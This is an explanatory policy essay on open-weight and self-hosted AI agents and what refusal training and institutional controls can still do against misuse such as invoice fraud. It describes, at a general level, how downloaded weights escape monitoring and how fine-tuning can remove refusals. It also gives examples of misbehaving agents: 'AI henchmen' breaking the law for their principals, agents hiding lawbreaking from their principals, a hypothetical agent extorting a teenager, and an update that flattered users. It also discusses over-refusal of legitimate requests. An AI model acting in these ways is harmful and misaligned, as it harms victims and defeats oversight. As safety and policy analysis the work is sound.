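# Open-weight, self-hosted and offshore AI agents: what refusal training and institutional controls can still do

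## How an AI agent comes to run outside any provider's control

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Someone who connects such a model to tools and runs it on machines they control has a self-hosted AI agent, which they can use without going through an AI company. The agent is also offshore if those machines or their operator are in a country that does not cooperate with the authorities where the harm occurs.

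Governments and AI companies rely on two kinds of safeguard to keep AI out of crime. One is the model's trained refusal to help with illegal acts. The other is institutional controls: licences, customer checks, monitoring, hardware rules and prosecution. Both are easiest to apply while a company runs the model on its own computers. People disagree about how much of either still works once the model runs elsewhere, and much of the answer depends on who holds the model, where it runs and who can switch it off.

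### Weights, refusal and agents

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as the mathematical parameters that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs. These parameters are numbers, and training adjusts them until the output is good. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The weights are stored as files, which people can copy like any other files.

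"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the code that produced them. aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes the result as a finished product without the process behind it. Withholding the data and code makes it harder for an auditor to find out what the model learned from, but a criminal needs only the weights to run or alter the model.

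After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Developers therefore train it further, on examples and feedback that favour declining some requests and helping with the rest. The resulting disposition is spread through the same numerical weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, rather than stored as a separate list of forbidden requests.

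Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and businesses do it routinely. Harvey, an American legal AI company, spent about two months training Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in some 1,750 simulated legal work environments. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that the resulting model fully completed nearly twice as many legal tasks as the original. According to aicentral, smaller adjustments can take only hours on a single high-end graphics chip. Fine-tuning can also weaken or erase a trained refusal, and the effort this takes is called the model's tamper resistance.

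By itself, a model only produces output. It becomes an agent when another program gives it a goal and a list of tools, carries out the commands it writes, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle until the job is done. The agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions set the goal. In a demonstration by Amazon (2026), its model Ergo sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email from a single prompt, with no further human input.

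Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026. Other current open-weight models include Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, Muse Spark Open from Meta, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's V4 series. Measurements of how far they trail closed models differ by source. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives Kimi 65.7% and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wider gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which pools many tests: Kimi scores 47 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. The index is probably the better guide, since Moonshot selected the results on its own page. Even so, the pessimistic estimate in Tom's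 Hardware of the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, is only about nine months.

### What travels with a copy

A company that serves a model to the public uses other programs and procedures to control its use. Users open accounts and may have to prove who they are. One filter checks requests before they reach the model, and another checks its answers. Staff and software look for patterns of misuse, and the company can close an account or withdraw the model. These controls all operate outside the model's weights, whereas refusal training changes the weights themselves.

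Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards that are in the weights. Developers can publish a filter alongside them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that disabling it is trivial for anyone who has the model. The filter is a separate program, so the user can choose not to run it. Customer checks and monitoring also fail, because they work only when requests pass through a computer that the provider controls, and requests to a downloaded copy don't.

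So every unaltered copy carries the trained refusal, while the accounts, filters, monitoring and ability to withdraw access stay with the developer. The refusal is less secure than it was, though, because anyone who has the weights can change them. Copies also carry any gaps in the model's knowledge. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the released model solves 81% of a set of hard security problems, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction, so the restriction weakened the model but left most of its ability on these problems intact.

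A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Sites like Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual offenders. A motivated offender can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

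Open-weight models appeal to honest users partly because the developer cannot withdraw a copy they run themselves. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working, as aicentral observed. Organisations running open-weight models on their own machines faced no such disruption. For the same reason, a developer cannot withdraw a model from a fraudster who runs it independently.

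Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model from everyone. Moonshot had that option for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered through its own service from October 23, 2026 before publishing the weights on November 4. Z.ai still has that option with its newest flagship, GLM-5.4. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the company will publish the weights once it has finished strengthening the model's safety, but has not set a date.

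### Six deployment arrangements

There are several cases between an agent running on the developer's own service and one running on a machine nobody knows about. In this table, "stop" means stopping only the running copy, since the operator may have another.

| Deployment arrangement | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, potentially down to each request and answer | The developer |
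| An open-weight model served by another company | The serving company, to the extent that it inspects or keeps requests | The serving company |
| Rented machines on which the user installs the model | The cloud company sees the customer, the payments and the load, but ordinarily not the requests | The cloud company |
| The user's own hardware | The user | The user, or police who find the machine |
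| A host in an uncooperative jurisdiction | The host, if it cares to look | The host or its own government |
| Someone else's machine, used without permission | The intruder, and the owner if the owner notices | The owner, once aware |

A developer can restrict access to a model it hosts, whatever its reason. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run short of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It planned to let other organisations host the model themselves ten days after the unveiling.

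These other hosts are often large and respectable. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that the model is available through Google's and Amazon's clouds and from the Dutch company Nebius. Such hosts can do nearly everything a developer can, but they may prefer not to look at customers' prompts. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon runs Ergo on its Bedrock service without storing prompts or answers or giving its operators access to them. Businesses with confidential data want this privacy. Automatic checks could still run on requests as they pass through, but investigators could not read the prompts later.

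Licences give the developer some control over such companies. According to Metro Libre, a firm that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Z.ai requires a safety review from the largest providers of GLM-5.3. These terms bind companies that can be located and have revenue to lose, but nothing in the model files enforces them against anyone else.

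A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows even less. It has a payment record and a customer's name, which may be false, and it can shut the machines off. It would normally learn about a crime only from a complaint. Governments can still act through these companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese entities. That change was aimed at the development of Chinese models, which requires a lot of capacity for a long time. A single fraudster's agent needs much less, so it is harder to find.

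No hosting provider controls an agent that runs on the user's own hardware. Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *AI Goes Off the Grid* that regulators can track data centres because they need investment, power and a physical site, while a model on a home computer can work offline and leave nothing for them to detect. This is truer of small models than of large ones. Meta built its Muse Glimmer for a computer with a single graphics card, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, whereas Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. An agent working against other people must also go online at some point, which makes its messages and payments visible even if the model is not.

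An uncooperative host may be able to see everything an agent does, but nobody accountable to the victim can make it look, hand over records or shut the agent down. If the agent has broken into a stranger's machine, the owner has the right to stop it but doesn't know it is there. Investigators who trace the agent will also reach the owner first.

The user can move from one arrangement to another. If a cloud company closes his account, he loses some time and perhaps some money, but he can copy the weights to a different machine and carry on. If the developer closes his account on its own service, he loses access to the model, at least until he manages to open another account.

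### Three senses of "offshore"

An agent can be foreign in its developer, its host or its operator, and each of these removes a different legal power.

American authorities have no direct way to make a foreign developer such as Moonshot test a model before release, train it to refuse or hold back the weights, but they keep their full powers over anyone who runs the model on American soil. Sokhansanj notes that people can host DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, anywhere and need not use DeepSeek's servers in China. According to Xataka, 2,000 engineers at Revolut, the London financial company, program with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on the company's own servers, and Revolut is still subject to British law when they do. A government may also choose not to use its power over domestic developers. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight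 models through its voluntary safety tests, Business Standard reported. That power is most useful before the weights are released, because a government can still punish the company afterwards, but doing so does not take the model out of circulation.

Investigators have no power to search or seize a machine hosted abroad, demand its records or order it shut down, so they have to ask the host country's government. They can still arrest an operator who lives in their own country if they can identify him without access to the machine.

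When the operator is abroad, prosecutors may be able to charge him because the loss occurred in their country, but they cannot arrest or question him there unless another state hands him over. If he has rented a machine in the victim's country, though, the authorities can have it switched off even while he remains abroad.

A foreign developer alone does not make an agent offshore in the sense that matters to an investigator. A friendly foreign government will often answer a formal request, though slowly. The case is hard when the operator and the host are both in places that will not help, because the investigator can then reach only the victim and whatever banks and email companies the fraud has to pass through.

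### One request, followed twice

Suppose that a man tells an agent to run an invoice fraud, in which companies pay bills that they do not owe.

Someone who wants to misuse an agent on the developer's own service needs an account, and a customer check may turn him away or record who he is. A filter then screens his instruction, and the model is trained to refuse harmful requests. If he gets past both by presenting the job as ordinary bookkeeping, the agent still has to work through many steps on the developer's computers, where monitoring may detect a suspicious pattern even if no single step looks wrong. The developer can close the account, search for similar ones and give its records to the police. Any of these checks may fail, and a good disguise may defeat several at once, but the developer can learn from the failure and change the service for every user.

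If the same man runs a downloaded model on his own hardware, he needs no account, and no filter runs unless he installs one. Only the model's refusal training can stop the agent from taking its first step, and he may have picked a version that somebody else has already fine-tuned to comply. If the model does refuse, nobody is alerted and he can keep trying. The next people who can intervene work outside AI: the email company that carries the message, the clerk who opens the invoice, the bank that moves the money, and the police if they can find him. They could intervene in the first case too, but so could the AI provider.

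If he runs his copy on a rented machine, a cloud company is involved again. It can shut him down but probably won't know that it should. If the machine is abroad, the police may need another government's help to reach it. Each change of arrangement adds or removes a party, and the question is what remains of trained refusal and institutional controls in each of the six arrangements.

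## The case for institutional controls instead of refusal

One view is that an agent should do what its principal intends, even if the principal is the invoice fraudster, and that banks, police and courts should be responsible for stopping fraud. This view has a respectable starting point in AI safety research, where nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably do what anyone intends, honest or not.

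### What intent alignment asks for

Researchers call that aim intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about the field, that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. By this definition, an agent that pays the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice is still aligned, but one that ignores the invoices to pursue some other goal isn't. An agent that sends forged invoices because a fraudster asked for them is aligned with the fraudster.

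Christiano told an interviewer in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that his estimate of the risk, about 10%, covered only cases where people tried to build an AI that did what they wanted and got one that wasn't trying to. It excluded most of what people normally worry about. Ajeya Cotra similarly writes in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent. She gives the example of Kim Jong-un using perfectly aligned AIs to surveil and crush dissidents.

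So neither of them argues that agents should help criminals or that crime should be left to institutions. They separate whether an agent obeys from whether its obedience is good for the world. Someone who wants institutions to handle the second question can accept both definitions, and so can someone who wants the model to refuse. Neither definition covers open weights.

Some of the scholars who met at the University of Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI come closest to holding the institutional view. Law-following AI means agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, even when the principal insists. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some participants thought existing liability rules, suitably adapted, could give private users adequate incentives to keep their agents lawful.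 Those participants were discussing private users in general, not people running altered copies at home. No one cited here makes the argument from open weights, so what follows is the best version one can build from these parts.

### Why leave crime to institutions?

Start with the case that would hold even if no company ever published its weights.

An agent that nobody can steer will not reliably follow the law either, which is some reason to put obedience first. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the main advocates of law-following agents, accept this in *Law-Following AI*. They say intent alignment is necessary to control AI systems at all, and that researchers generally assume it is easier to achieve than alignment with moral values. They also acknowledge that many scholars prefer rules that penalise harm after it happens to rules that require permission beforehand.

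To decide whether to refuse, the agent also has to make a legal judgment with very little information. Suppose someone asks for an invoice that imitates a particular supplier's layout. They may be planning fraud, or they may be training clerks at their company to spot forgeries. A court would hear both sides, look at evidence and allow an appeal. The agent has to decide at once from one person's account, which may be false. If it refuses wrongly, the user usually has nobody to appeal to.

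Agents that refuse every unlawful request could also enforce the law too strictly. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues record this as one of the workshop's main worries. In their data protection example, European privacy law goes from being enforced selectively to being enforced by automatic monitoring of everything on the internet, which could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. Police and prosecutors ignore trivial breaches, but an agent that refuses every unlawful request has no such discretion unless someone designs it in. It might also use that discretion badly. For example, a model that had learned that men commit more violent crime could refuse a man something it would do for a woman.

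Finally, developers' refusals may reflect developers' politics. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and declined to draw a white couple, though it would draw couples of other races. O'Keefe and colleagues think refusals should follow democratically made law instead of a company's own values. That would address the complaint about legitimacy, but the agent would still be deciding whether to refuse based on one person's account.

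These arguments count strongly against an agent that polices parking rules, but barely against one that declines to forge invoices. Nobody thinks fraud law works only because the police overlook most fraud. Advocates of law-following agents also care mainly about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), and they are open to letting agents take some legal risk. The general case for institutions is therefore a good reason to keep refusals few. Showing that refusal is pointless even for serious crime requires a further argument, based on the availability of open-weight models.

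### The objection from open weights

The argument is that refusal doesn't stop the fraudster, because he can retrain a downloaded model or find a retrained copy. Refusal still affects everyone who uses the model as published. Nearly all of those people are honest, and they are the ones who run into mistaken refusals, like the manager with the training exercise. A safeguard that hinders honest users but barely affects the offender is a poor use of effort, so developers and governments should work on institutional controls instead.

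The first step assumes that offenders will find an altered copy of a model because they can. Suppose that thirty of every hundred people who ask a model for help with a fraud would go to that trouble. Refusal would still hinder the other seventy. The argument works only if nearly all of them would look for an altered copy. That seems plausible for patient professionals, who only have to find a suitable copy once. It is less plausible for people who act on impulse, and criminologists have long found impulsiveness to be common among offenders.

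Honest users sometimes need refusal too, which counts against the claim that it mainly burdens them. A small firm might tell its agent to collect overdue bills, and the agent might find that debtors pay faster when it sends them fake court orders. The firm never asked for this and would be horrified to learn of it. An agent that refuses to use illegal means protects both the firm and the debtors, so the firm has no reason to remove that refusal. The objection that users can strip refusal out of open-weight models applies to refusing a determined criminal's orders, but not to this use of refusal.

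The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if refusal is useless against the fraudster, institutions won't necessarily do better, and the institutional controls people usually propose for AI are no more effective.

### The same offender needs no account

Customer checks and monitoring miss people who run downloaded models at home, and a licence requirement won't deter anyone already prepared to commit fraud.

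Downloading the weights undermines account-based controls more than it undermines refusal. An offender avoids the customer check just by downloading the model, but to escape refusal he also has to alter his copy or find an altered one. The argument that refusal is futile because offenders can get copies therefore applies even more strongly to account-based controls.

The objection favours institutions only if they can reach something other than his access to the model. There are four obvious candidates.

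Institutions can act against the offender himself. Fraud is a crime whether he uses a typewriter, a rented agent or a model on his own computer, and the police can arrest him if they know who he is and he lives within their reach.

His victims can report him. A company that has paid a false invoice often finds out when the real supplier asks to be paid. The victim's complaint can start an investigation without any help from an AI company.

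The money is a third point of contact, because the fraudster has to get it into an account that he or an associate can use. A bank that acts quickly can freeze or return it. The bank may also know who opened the account, although that may be someone paid to lend his name.

Lastly, a government can impose duties on the developer before it publishes the weights, while one identifiable company still holds them. Whether governments should do this is a separate dispute. Such duties also come too late for any model that the man already has.

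The first three are ordinary crime control and would work in much the same way if he had no AI. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on which model he uses or where it runs. But how well they work depends on the crime, and O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an extortion in 2028 that would strain all three. An agent poses as an ordinary member of a chat group for cryptocurrency enthusiasts and notices a teenager whose holdings have jumped to more than $100,000. It buys information about him from data brokers, then threatens to send humiliating fabricated images to hundreds of people he knows. The teenager pays $90,000 in cryptocurrency, and the agent passes it through a mixer, a service that obscures where coins came from.

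A frightened teenager may never report this. No bank handles the payment, so none can reverse it. If he does go to the police, they can ask the chat service about the account and the brokers about who bought the data, but their records may show only false names. Institutions can deal much more easily with invoice fraud against a company that has an accounts department and a bank.

### Deterring someone who runs the model at home

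Institutions can succeed without catching every offender if they make the crime not worth the risk for enough people. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how self-hosting affects this tradeoff.

Suppose a fraud brings in 50,000 and the penalty, counting prison, fines and a ruined reputation, is as bad for the offender as losing 1,000,000. Assume he weighs gains and losses evenly and has spent the money by the time anyone catches him. The police have a 10% chance of catching him if he uses an agent on a provider's service, and a 3% chance if he hosts the agent himself. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

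| Situation | Expected gain | Chance of penalty | Expected penalty | Balance for the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a provider's service | 50,000 | 10% | 100,000 | −50,000 |
| Self-hosted agent | 50,000 | 3% | 30,000 | +20,000 |
| Self-hosted agent, and banks recover half of such payments | 25,000 | 3% | 30,000 | −5,000 |

With these numbers, the fraud is unprofitable once the chance of punishment passes 5%, so moving the agent home makes it profitable. If the chance is 10%, a man who keeps going until the police catch him commits ten frauds on average and takes 500,000 before paying a penalty of 1,000,000. At 3%, he commits about 33 and takes nearly 1,700,000, which is more than the penalty.

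Self-hosting changes a fraudster's chance of being caught but not the penalty, because the law against fraud applies equally wherever the model runs. The chance of being caught depends partly on evidence, which a provider's records and monitoring can supply. A fraudster who runs the model at home can choose to keep no records. The difference is smaller if the provider also deletes its records. For example, OpenAI deletes messages sent in ChatGPT's temporary mode after thirty days, so they may be gone if a victim takes two months to notice the fraud.

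Nobody knows whether the real figures are anything like 10% and 3%. If investigators solve most invoice frauds by tracing the payments, losing the provider's records would matter much less, and the two figures would be close together. But self-hosting probably leaves the police worse off than they were before AI companies existed, because agents can also replace human accomplices who might talk, such as a forger or someone to write the emails. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent won't betray its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence. Its memory can be erased, and it doesn't do the impulsive things that often give criminal enterprises away.

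Legislatures could raise the penalty. In the example it would have to exceed about 1,670,000 to make up for the lower chance of punishment, and a court can decently imprison someone for only so long over a 50,000 fraud. Recovering the proceeds looks more promising. In the last row of the table, the police are no better at finding the offender, but the fraud is no longer profitable because the banks recover half of what he steals. Recovering slightly more than 40% would be enough.

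This matters even more when the operator is abroad in a country that won't extradite him. His chance of punishment may be close to zero, and a severe sentence adds nothing to the expected penalty if nobody can impose it. Banks can still stop the payment if it passes through them.

### Users who did not order the crime

Deterrence is aimed at people who intend to break the law, and the firm collecting overdue bills did not intend to. In cases like this, lawyers look to civil liability, under which the debtors could sue the firm for the harm its agent caused.

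One model is the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Several scholars have proposed extending it to AI agents, so that the principal would sometimes be strictly liable. In those cases, people harmed by an agent wouldn't have to prove that the firm using it had been careless or had known what the agent was doing. This is especially useful for self-hosted agents. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent might hide its lawbreaking even from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. When a firm controls the only records, requiring proof of what it knew also gives it a reason not to keep any.

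Such a rule would give an identifiable firm with assets a strong reason to choose a lawful agent and supervise it. The rule would work even if the firm hosted the agent itself, because the debtors know who was demanding payment. However, the workshop scholars noted that it may be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when the agent used criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction.

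A firm insured against such claims feels the threat of a lawsuit mainly through its premium, so liability makes it more careful only if the insurer can price the risk or help to reduce it. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the sceptics at the workshop doubted insurers could do either, because insurance seems not to have improved security practices much in the similar field of cybersecurity. Insurers are beginning to offer policies written specifically for AI, but it is too early to say whether these will do better. An insurer will presumably find a self-hosted agent harder to assess than a standard commercial service, because the firm may have retrained the model and the insurer must rely on the firm's account of how it behaves.

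### Can punishment afterwards be enough?

O'Keefe and his co-authors think penalties after the fact should play a part but aren't enough, at least where the stakes are high. They argue that lawless behaviour by agents will often be difficult or costly to detect, that causation may be hard to prove, and that some corporate defendants will have put their assets out of reach. Their most important reason is that legal immunities protect governments and officials from lawsuits, which has little bearing on a fraudster running an agent at home. How well do the other three reasons apply to him?

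The point about detection applies fully to crimes that nobody complains about. If a self-hosted agent quietly falsifies a tax return or reads a competitor's email, there may be no report to start an investigation. Invoice fraud usually comes to light, but it is hard to find out who did it. That difficulty accounts for the gap between 10% and 3% in the example, and institutional controls have no general way to close it.

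Causation is a smaller problem for prosecutors than for people seeking compensation. If the police can show that a man used an agent to defraud a company, it makes little difference who trained the model. This matters much more when a victim can't find him and wants to sue the developer instead. The developer may have published a model that refused, a stranger may have retrained it to comply, and the fraudster may have added his own tools. The developer will argue that the other two caused the loss, and a court may well agree.

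Individuals may also be unable to pay, since someone who has spent the proceeds has nothing for victims to collect. That person can still go to prison, which is one reason criminal law matters more than lawsuits here. A company can't be imprisoned, and a shell company that owns nothing and runs an altered agent would be close to immune from civil claims unless investigators could find the people behind it.

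Another difficulty, which may be the most serious, is that an agent which merely does what its principal intends lacks the fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality that restrain a human agent. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point about government, but it also applies to a criminal business. A man who needs twenty people to run a large fraud has to find twenty who are willing to risk prison, and any of them may refuse or go to the police. If he uses twenty AI agents instead, the law can deter only him. Refusal training could restore some of that reluctance, but if all twenty agents run on the same weights, he has to remove it only once.

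## The case for refusal built into the model

In their law review article on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues argue for giving AI agents some of the reluctance to break the law that a criminal's human helpers feel. They write mainly about agents that work for governments, but their argument also matters for people who download a model, because refusal training is a safeguard that comes with the weights.

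### Henchmen and law-following agents

They start from loyal agents, which consistently act for their principal's benefit and follow his instructions. A law-following agent is also loyal, but it refuses illegal orders and doesn't take illegal shortcuts. What they call an "AI henchman" treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal, and breaks it whenever doing so is in his interest on balance.

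A henchman would obey most laws most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he could lose the whole cargo in a traffic stop. So nobody could reliably identify a henchman by watching it do ordinary office work. It would act differently from a law-following agent when a crime would benefit the principal and the principal is unlikely to get caught, which is roughly the position of someone who runs an agent at home.

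They expect henchmen to find buyers. Most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt someone for them, but many wouldn't mind if it committed minor legal violations. Every constraint also makes the agent a little less useful to the person paying for it, so developers have a commercial reason to leave them out.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined that programmers would tell a law-following agent what is illegal by translating particular laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language and search for changes to them. When the law is unclear, the agent might predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence, because neither would make the act legal.

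Fraud is a harder case, because the crime depends on what someone knows or intends, and people dispute whether an AI has mental states. The article suggests that for many purposes the dispute doesn't matter. For example, an agent that never makes a false or misleading statement to obtain someone's property complies with a law against obtaining property by false written statements, whatever mental states it has, if any.

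For invoice fraud, this means the agent must not bill a company for goods nobody delivered. The fraudster can lie to the agent about the delivery. One possible test in the article is whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. An agent that had heard only a plausible lie would pass this test, and the fraud would go ahead. But the lie gets harder to keep up as the agent does more of the work, because it may notice the missing delivery note, the changed bank details and the customer's puzzled replies.

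### Why design, when there are already penalties?

Human agents have a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and an employee who commits a crime on the boss's orders is still liable for it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agency law developed around agents whom the courts could hold responsible. They argue that because the threat of punishment can't restrain an AI agent, its designers should restrain it.

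They find a precedent in company law. American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors who intentionally cause a company to break the law breach their duties to it. The law therefore shapes what kind of organisation a company is, as well as penalising particular acts. They also draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's broader idea that physical or digital design can constrain behaviour as a rule does, in the way a speed bump slows drivers even when no police officer is watching.

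Refusal training does something similar on a home computer, except that there the driver owns the road and can dig up the bump.

If whoever runs the model leaves its refusal training intact, that training has advantages that institutional controls lack. It is present in every unaltered copy, including copies nobody knows about. It works on a rented server, a home computer or a machine that an intruder has taken over. It also works before there is a victim, whereas the police usually need a complaint.

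Refusal built into the model also works without a cooperative government. Suppose the fraudster and his hosting provider are both in a country that ignores foreign requests for help. A warrant from the victim's country is useless there, but the model will refuse him just as it would refuse someone in the victim's town. National laws conflict, so a developer would have to decide which ones its model should follow. That is a serious problem for rules on speech, for example, but a much smaller one for forged invoices and blackmail, which are crimes almost everywhere.

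Refusal training also constrains the agents of every honest user who leaves it in place. Without it, a firm's debt-collection agent might send debtors fake court orders.

Built-in refusal could also protect privacy. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if the state could trust agents to obey the law, it would need fewer investigations and have less reason to intrude on the people who use them. This matters a great deal for self-hosted agents because, without refusal, the main way to find out what they are doing is to search or monitor their users' computers, and most of the people searched would be innocent.

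### Who would owe the duty?

At present the law imposes duties on people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. O'Keefe and colleagues would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but don't necessarily have rights. They report that some scholars at the Cambridge workshop worried this would draw attention away from developers. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks existing law could accommodate the idea. She notes that Spanish investment funds aren't legal persons, but they hold their own assets and authorities can fine them. An agent set up the same way would have a registered manager and money set aside for penalties. A fraudster will provide neither, so for self-hosted agents the duties that matter are those of the people around them.

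The article identifies four activities that a legislature could attach such a duty to and gives a sample rule for each. The last column shows how the rules apply to a man who downloads a model and retrains it to comply with illegal orders.

| Activity | Sample rule | Effect on the self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | Take reasonable care to ensure that it is law-following | Binds the original developer before release, and may bind the man if retraining counts as developing |
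| Possessing an agent | Do not knowingly possess one that is not law-following, with exceptions | Binds him as soon as he has the altered weights |
| Deploying an agent | Strict liability if it is not law-following | Binds people who offer altered copies to others, but not a man who keeps his to himself |
| Using an agent | Liability for knowingly using one that is not law-following | Binds him once he runs it |

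These rules can apply to people the authorities never find. The duty on use adds little against the fraudster, since fraud is already a crime. It may help prosecutors who can prove what he was running but not what he did with it. In the earlier deterrence example, it would raise the penalty but not the 3% chance of catching him.

The duty on deployment would seem to cover uploading a retrained model to a public site, because O'Keefe and colleagues use "deploying" to mean, roughly, making an agent available for others to use. One such upload can supply thousands of people who couldn't have retrained a model themselves. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest limiting the duty to commercial deployments to avoid overregulation. That limit would exempt a hobbyist who gives altered copies away, even though a free copy is at least as useful to a fraudster as a paid one.

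Only the possession rule could catch the man before he does anything else. The article proposes that possessing an agent could mean possessing its weights, and cites a Wisconsin law against knowingly taking computer programs or data without authorisation as an example of how legislatures already regulate digital possession. But that law punishes taking something without permission, and the publisher of an open-weight model lets everyone download it. A possession offence would have to ban having the file at all, as laws do with some weapons.

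It would also cover many innocent people. Researchers, for example, often work with models that have had no refusal training yet. A company that fine-tunes a model to write better contracts may weaken its refusals by accident. The word "knowingly" protects the company until someone tests the model and tells the company the result. After that, its legal position depends on the exceptions, which the sample rule leaves blank.

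Legislators would also have to decide whether to enforce these duties in advance or after something goes wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues think advance requirements may suit developers better than private users, because there are fewer developers and they can more easily bear the cost. Without requiring official approval, a law could make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. Someone choosing an open-weight model could then compare the published results, though these would describe the original model and not versions modified by others.

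### How far the authors would go

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't propose banning private AI henchmen. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), they say they have no strong opinion on how to regulate agents under private control. They think law-following agents would obviously be preferable, but that if private people use henchmen to do harm, police and civil suits "can likely provide a significant guardrail".

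They are firm about agents that exercise a government's coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. In these roles, a henchman would replace an official who might have refused an unlawful order, and legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. They suggest that Congress make funding for government agents conditional on proof that the agents follow the law.

In the longer article, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that badly designed approval rules for private agents could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty. They add that strict limits on possession could create risks of their own if agents become as powerful as they expect. One possible risk is that if only governments and a few large companies may hold powerful agents, everyone else has to trust them to behave well, and distrust of concentrated power is much of the reason for wanting law-following agents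 in government.

Anyone who wants to require refusal in every copy of a model therefore has to go further than the main advocates of law-following AI, who would leave private agents alone. One reason to go further is that their case for this relies on legal action against the operator, so it doesn't fully apply when he is offshore. Police can't arrest him, and a civil judgment may be worth nothing. But a ban on possessing models that don't refuse can't be enforced against him either.

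### Voidable contracts and agent IDs

The article also describes ways to make a henchman less useful without finding the person who runs it.

One option is to make a disadvantageous contract voidable, meaning the human could choose to cancel it, if an AI henchman induced them to agree to it. Courts already allow this when one side was justified in relying on the other's fraudulent or material misrepresentation. The new rule would help victims who can't point to a particular misrepresentation. But they would have to show that the other side's agent was a henchman, and the evidence would be on the other side's computer. A legislature could address this by presuming that an agent is a henchman if its operator won't let an expert test it.

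Such a rule would give foreign operators who want long-term business a reason to comply, since a supplier can enforce a contract in the customer's courts only if it is valid there. It wouldn't deter the invoice fraudster, who wants a single payment and has no intention of going to court. The victim would have a right to the money back but would get only what the bank could recover.

Agents could also refuse to deal with other agents that can't prove they follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could deploy agents that do this. The proof might be an "agent ID", a credential showing that the agent had met a minimum standard on tests of law-following. If a self-hosted agent tried to claim a tax refund, the tax office's agent would ask for its ID and end the exchange if it had none. Nobody would have to trace the machine or ask another country for help, because the applicant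 has to prove that it qualifies. If banks and large online shops adopted the same policy, an agent without an ID could do much less.

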